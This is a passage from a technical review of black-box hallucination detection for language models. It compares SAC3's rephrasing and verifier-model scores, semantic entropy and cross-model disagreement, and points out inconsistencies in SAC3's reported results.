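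SAC3-Q was also slower, even though it used fewer samples. On NQ-open it averaged 15.5 seconds per question with Llama and 29.4 with Qwen, compared with 13.4 and 12.2 for SelfCheckGPT and 9.5 and 9.0 for ConFactCheck.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, separated the effect of rephrasing from the effect of comparing answers more carefully. Their method starts from semantic entropy, a measure based on grouping answers by meaning. They added three rephrasings of each question and sampled eight answers to each. The original grouping step relied on a classifier that checks whether one answer implies another. They replaced that step with a procedure that also uses exact matches and a numerical measure of similarity.

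They tested each change alone and both together, with two models and three question-answering settings: questions from SQuAD with the relevant Wikipedia passage, the same kind of questions without it, and trivia questions. Rephrasing alone lowered AUROC in three of the six combinations of model and setting, including a fall from 0.614 to 0.547 for Llama on SQuAD with the passage. On average, it lowered AUROC by about one point. Better grouping alone raised AUROC in all six, by about seven points on average. They concluded that better grouping accounted for most of the improvement and that rephrasing brought modest gains, which is more favorable to rephrasing than these results are.

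Rephrasing had more effect when the grouping was already good. In those six cases, it raised AUROC by about five points in two, both with Qwen3-14B and no passage, and changed it by less than two points in the other four. Unlike SAC3-Q, this method samples at temperature 0.8 and measures the spread of all the answers instead of comparing each with the original. But the results suggest that rephrasing loses some of its benefit when the comparison step is weak, and SAC3-Q depends on a similar step.

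Better rephrasings might also help, if they don't change right answers as often as wrong ones. *Hallucination-R1* trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reword questions in ways that keep the meaning but are more likely to change a model's answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the trained model exposed more inconsistencies than an untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

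Differences in models, prompts and sampling settings make it hard to combine these results. Li and colleagues built their benchmark to remove these differences by comparing 16 detectors under the same conditions. Its three black-box methods are a word-overlap measure, SelfCheckGPT and the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't test rephrasing.

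## Asking a second model

SAC3's second check targets errors that the model repeats however the question is rephrased. It asks a different language model, called the verifier, the same questions.

### The verifier scores

The equivalence judge votes on each of the verifier's answers in the same way as for SAC3-Q. Zhang and colleagues compute two scores from these votes. SAC3-M, with M for "model", uses the verifier's answers to the original question, and SAC3-QM uses its answers to the rephrasings. If the verifier answers each question n times and there are k rephrasings, then:

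SAC3-M = Σ cᵢ / n, summed over the answers to the original question

SAC3-QM = Σ cᵢⱼ / (n × k), summed over the answers to the rephrasings

The final score adds both to SAC3-Q, with a weight λ on the verifier's part:

SAC3-all = SAC3-Q + λ (SAC3-M + SAC3-QM)

By default λ is 1, so the total runs from 0 to 3. In the paper's 3691 example, the verifier calls the number prime in reply to the original question and all three rephrasings. Each of the three scores is 1, so the wrong answer gets the maximum total of 3.

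With the default λ of 1, the verifier can contribute two of the score's three points, because the formula has two verifier terms and only one target term. Zhang and colleagues describe this default as giving the two models equal importance, but their maximum contributions would be equal only with a λ of 0.5. The formula also weights the verifier's answers unequally. In the experiments, the verifier answered the original question once and each of ten rephrasings once, and its answer to the original counts as much as the other ten together.

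### The number of calls

With those settings, SAC3-all takes about 53 model calls per question: one to write the rephrasings, 10 to filter them, 10 for the target model's answers, 11 for the verifier's answers and 21 for the judge. SAC3-Q alone takes 31, and SC2 takes 20.

These totals are calculated from the paper's settings. Zhang and colleagues leave rephrasing and judging out of their own comparison and mention them only as possible additional overhead. They count n answers for SC2 and 3n for SAC3-all, assuming every part of the method uses the same number of samples. Once the rephrasings exist, the two models can answer in parallel, so waiting time needn't grow as fast as the number of calls.

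### Results with two small verifiers

The paper tested two open models as verifiers, with gpt-3.5-turbo as the target. Falcon-7b-instruct has 7 billion parameters, and Guanaco-33b is a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion. The prime and senator columns show the percentage of wrong answers detected at a threshold of 0.5, and the other two show AUROC. The SAC3-QM rows also include the verifier's answer to the original question.

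| Score | Verifier | Primes | Senators | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC3-Q | none | 93.2 | 97.0 | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| SAC3-QM | Falcon-7b | 89.8 | 21.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| SAC3-QM | Guanaco-33b | 94.4 | 45.6 | 88.0 | 72.7 |
| SAC3-all | Falcon-7b | 97.8 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| SAC3-all | Guanaco-33b | 99.4 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 77.2 |

Guanaco's answers alone gave a higher AUROC than the target model's answers to the rephrasings on HotpotQA, but a lower one on NQ-open. Falcon's answers alone scored 67.5 on NQ-open, below the 70.5 that SC2 reached by resampling. Adding either verifier to SAC3-Q barely changed the NQ-open result. Each of these AUROCs has a standard error of roughly two to three points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

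The paper's introduction gives 88.0% and 77.2% as the results of "our approach" on these two sets, but no single version of the method achieved both. SAC3-QM with Guanaco scored 88.0% on the first set and 72.7% on NQ-open. SAC3-all with the same verifier scored 87.0% and 77.2%, which is a fairer summary of the results.

The results on the prime-number questions are weak evidence for the verifiers, as they were for SAC3-Q, because a model that always answers "prime" would get a perfect score.

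### The refusal problem

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on the senator questions to refusals. They report that both verifiers declined to answer a large portion of the questions because they lacked information.

This explanation doesn't fit the scoring rule. The answer under test was always yes, and a reply such as "I don't have enough information" doesn't mean the same thing, so the judge should vote 1. Since every answer in this test was wrong, frequent refusals should have raised the detection rate towards 100%. Instead it fell to 21.0% with Falcon and 45.6% with Guanaco.

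If the refusals caused the drop, they must therefore have received some other score. The judge may have counted them as agreement, as it did with one noncommittal reply in the example on the code page. Scoring each refusal as 0.5 would also explain the result, because a verifier that refused every time would then produce a score of exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold. Or refusals may have mattered less than the paper suggests, and the verifiers may often have wrongly answered yes themselves.

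Counting refusals as disagreement would raise the detection rate without making the detector any better, because it would also flag the correct answer, "no", as a hallucination. If a verifier refuses every question, its score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever value a refusal gets. It makes more sense to leave refusals out of the average and report how many there were.

### A total below one of its parts

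A separate problem is that the senator results for SAC3-all are inconsistent with its formula. None of the formula's three terms can be negative, so the total can't be lower than SAC3-Q, and any answer that scores above 0.5 on SAC3-Q must also score above 0.5 on SAC3-all. At that threshold, SAC3-Q detected 97.0% of the wrong answers, so SAC3-all should have detected at least as many, but the paper reports 84.6% and 85.6% for SAC3-all.

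The most likely explanation is that the researchers rescaled the total before applying the threshold, for example by dividing it by 3 to bring it back to a range of 0 to 1. If an answer scores 0.8 on SAC3-Q, 0 on SAC3-M and 0.2 on SAC3-QM, the sum is 1.0, which is above the threshold, but a third of that is 0.33, which is below it. The paper doesn't mention rescaling.

Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the AUROCs on HotpotQA and NQ-open would stay the same. But someone who applied a threshold of 0.5 to the raw sum would flag many correct answers, because an answer with only 0.2 on each of the three scores has a sum of 0.6.

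### How much weight to give the verifier

With λ at 0, SAC3-all is the same as SAC3-Q. As λ grows, the verifier has more influence on how the answers rank. Zhang and colleagues recommend a λ above 1 for a verifier that specializes in the subject of the questions and below 1 for a small general model. When they varied λ, higher values worked better on HotpotQA, where the verifier outperformed the target model, and lower values worked better on NQ-open, where the target model was competitive. A user would need some questions with known answers to find out which case applies.

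Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, studied the same trade-off without rephrasings. They paired five open models as target and verifier in 20 combinations, and drew ten answers from each model at temperature 1.0. A classifier estimated how far each answer implied each of the others. Their score is (1 − λ) times the average disagreement among the target's answers plus λ times the average disagreement between the target's answers and the verifier's. With weaker verifiers, intermediate values of λ worked best.

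To estimate how much detection could improve without a verifier, they also trained a neural network on the table of agreement scores between the target's own answers, with labels showing which answers were wrong. The best existing self-consistency method performed nearly as well as this network for all three target models tested on two sets of questions. A better formula for combining the same agreement scores would therefore add little, although a better way of comparing the answers might still help.

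Adding the verifier's answers raised the limit, even in some cases where the verifier was weaker than the target. In one example, Llama-3-70B was asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)" and named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten samples, while Mixtral-8x7B correctly named Chris Rea in all ten. Disagreement was only 0.183 among Llama's own answers but 0.922 between the two models. A weaker model can help because it only needs to be right on some of the questions that the stronger one gets wrong.

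### How often two models make the same mistake

A verifier can't catch an error that it repeats. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) measured how often this happens using eight open models from four developers. Each model answered 6,000 questions at temperature 0. Chejarla compared each answer with a new sample from the same model at temperature 0.8, the same model's answer to an alternate prompt, and the answer of a similarly sized model from another developer.

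The alternate prompts changed the task more than SAC3's rephrasings do. Some reversed the order of multiple-choice options. Others had the model write the equations before the solution to a math problem, or name the key fact behind a short answer.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of wrong answers that the check repeated, then the percentage of right answers that it agreed with. A good check has a low first number and a high second one.

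| Questions | Same model, resampled | Same model, alternate prompt | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 46 / 96 | 43 / 93 | 32 / 97 |
| SVAMP (math) | 43 / 98 | 39 / 97 | 30 / 97 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 72 / 95 | 54 / 91 | 44 / 90 |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 77 / 98 | 49 / 97 | 41 / 97 |
| TriviaQA (short answer) | 46 / 91 | 37 / 86 | 22 / 83 |
| NQ-Open (short answer) | 41 / 83 | 27 / 74 | 19 / 67 |

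Resampling the same model repeated the original error 41–77% of the time, using an alternate prompt repeated it 27% to about 55% of the time, and asking another model repeated it 19–44% of the time. The other model repeated the fewest errors on all six sets. It repeated errors most often on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options. Errors on yes-or-no questions should be even harder to catch, because a verifier that also answers wrongly must give the same wrong answer.

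### The cost in false alarms

The second model's answers also contradicted more of the correct answers, at 3–33% across datasets, compared with 2–17% for resampled answers from the original model. The gap was widest on NQ-Open, where the rates were 33% and 17%.

Asking another model instead of resampling is more worthwhile when the target model is often wrong, because there are more errors to catch and fewer right answers for a verifier to dispute. On NQ-Open, where the target models averaged only 26% accuracy, it would catch roughly 160 more errors per 1,000 questions and cause about 40 more false alarms. On MMLU, where accuracy averaged 80.5%, it would catch only about 55 more errors for the same number of extra false alarms.

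Some false alarms came from differences in wording. Chejarla counted two short answers as matching only if they were identical apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles, so "Yale" and "Yale University" would not match. SAC3's equivalence judge is meant to handle such cases. But when Chejarla replaced exact matching with a small classifier that compared meanings, AUROC on the two short-answer sets fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement. In a sample of 200 pairs that the classifier treated as equivalent, 8% were clearly different answers, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi".

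### A smaller version of SAC3

Chejarla also tested a score modelled on SAC3 that needs only four model calls. The target model and another model each answer the original prompt and the alternate one, and the score counts how many of the other three answers agree with the target's original answer. The score's AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.829 for semantic entropy with ten samples from the target model. The score also cost less than half as much and was the best of the compared methods on each of the eight models.

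Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage because it used only one model. When Chejarla split its ten samples evenly between the two models, its AUROC reached 0.846, still below the four-call score. Counting agreement with nine resamples from the target model gave 0.836, compared with 0.852 for one alternate prompt and one answer from another model. All these scores used the models' stated confidence to break ties.

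This supports SAC3's basic idea of varying both the question and the model. It isn't a direct test of SAC3, because it used alternate prompts instead of rephrasings, weighted each check equally and compared the answers without a language-model judge.

The three-call version leaves out the other model's answer to the alternate prompt. Chejarla tested it as a filter that accepts an answer only if all three agree. The filter accepted 70.1% of the answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all answers. But 16% of the errors passed. If the two checks had missed errors independently, only about 10% would have passed, by a rough calculation from the averages in the table. An error that passes one check is therefore more likely than other errors to pass the other check. Adding the fourth call reduced the share of errors that passed to about 12%, but the filter accepted only 66.2%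 of answers.

The verifier's strength also mattered. Across pairings of models from different developers, a single check by a stronger model gave an average AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.799 for a weaker one. GLM 5, the most accurate model in the study, had only weaker models to check it and benefited least. Anyone checking the best available model will have the same problem.

### Calling the verifier only when needed

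Xue and colleagues tried to reduce computation by accepting an answer if the target's resamples agreed strongly, rejecting it if they disagreed strongly, and consulting the verifier only in the cases in between. The full improvement in AUROC was about 7 to 10 points. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, their method kept 95% of that improvement and reduced the verifier's computation by 13.5% to 28%, depending on the set of questions.

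The method reduced use of the verifier only modestly, consulting it on 72% to 86.5% of questions. When it consulted the verifier on 40% to 49% of questions, it kept only 70% of the improvement. The method also needs questions with known answers to set its thresholds, and Xue and colleagues used 400 for each set.

Consulting the verifier less often would save more, but it would also mean accepting more answers only because the target gives them consistently. These include the repeated errors that a verifier is supposed to catch. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) object to the approach for this reason in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks and found that disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best when the target was most consistent. Among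 the most consistent 5% of cases, disagreement was still significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Chejarla's results support the same conclusion. In an adaptation of Xue and colleagues' method, the target model answered three times, and the adaptation consulted a second model only if those answers differed, which happened on 23% of questions. The AUROC for detecting errors in the original answer was 0.795, compared with 0.852 for the three-call version that always consulted the second model. Because the adaptation required only unanimity instead of using tuned thresholds, it skipped the second model far more often than Xue and colleagues did in their most successful settings.

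### Questions with many right answers

Disagreement between models is less informative when a question has many acceptable answers. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models. Using several models raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, where most questions have one short answer. The gains were smaller on tasks such as answering questions about scientific papers, where correct answers can differ in content or style. For summaries, disagreement between models predicted errors poorly because two good summaries of the same text can have little in common.

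*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) adapts the idea to long text. Its system, Finch-Zk, developed at Amazon Web Services, splits an answer into sentences and checks each one against several models' replies to reworded prompts. When all the replies came from one model instead, Finch-Zk's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 65.1 to 62.0 for whole answers and from 49.2 to 48.5 for single sentences.
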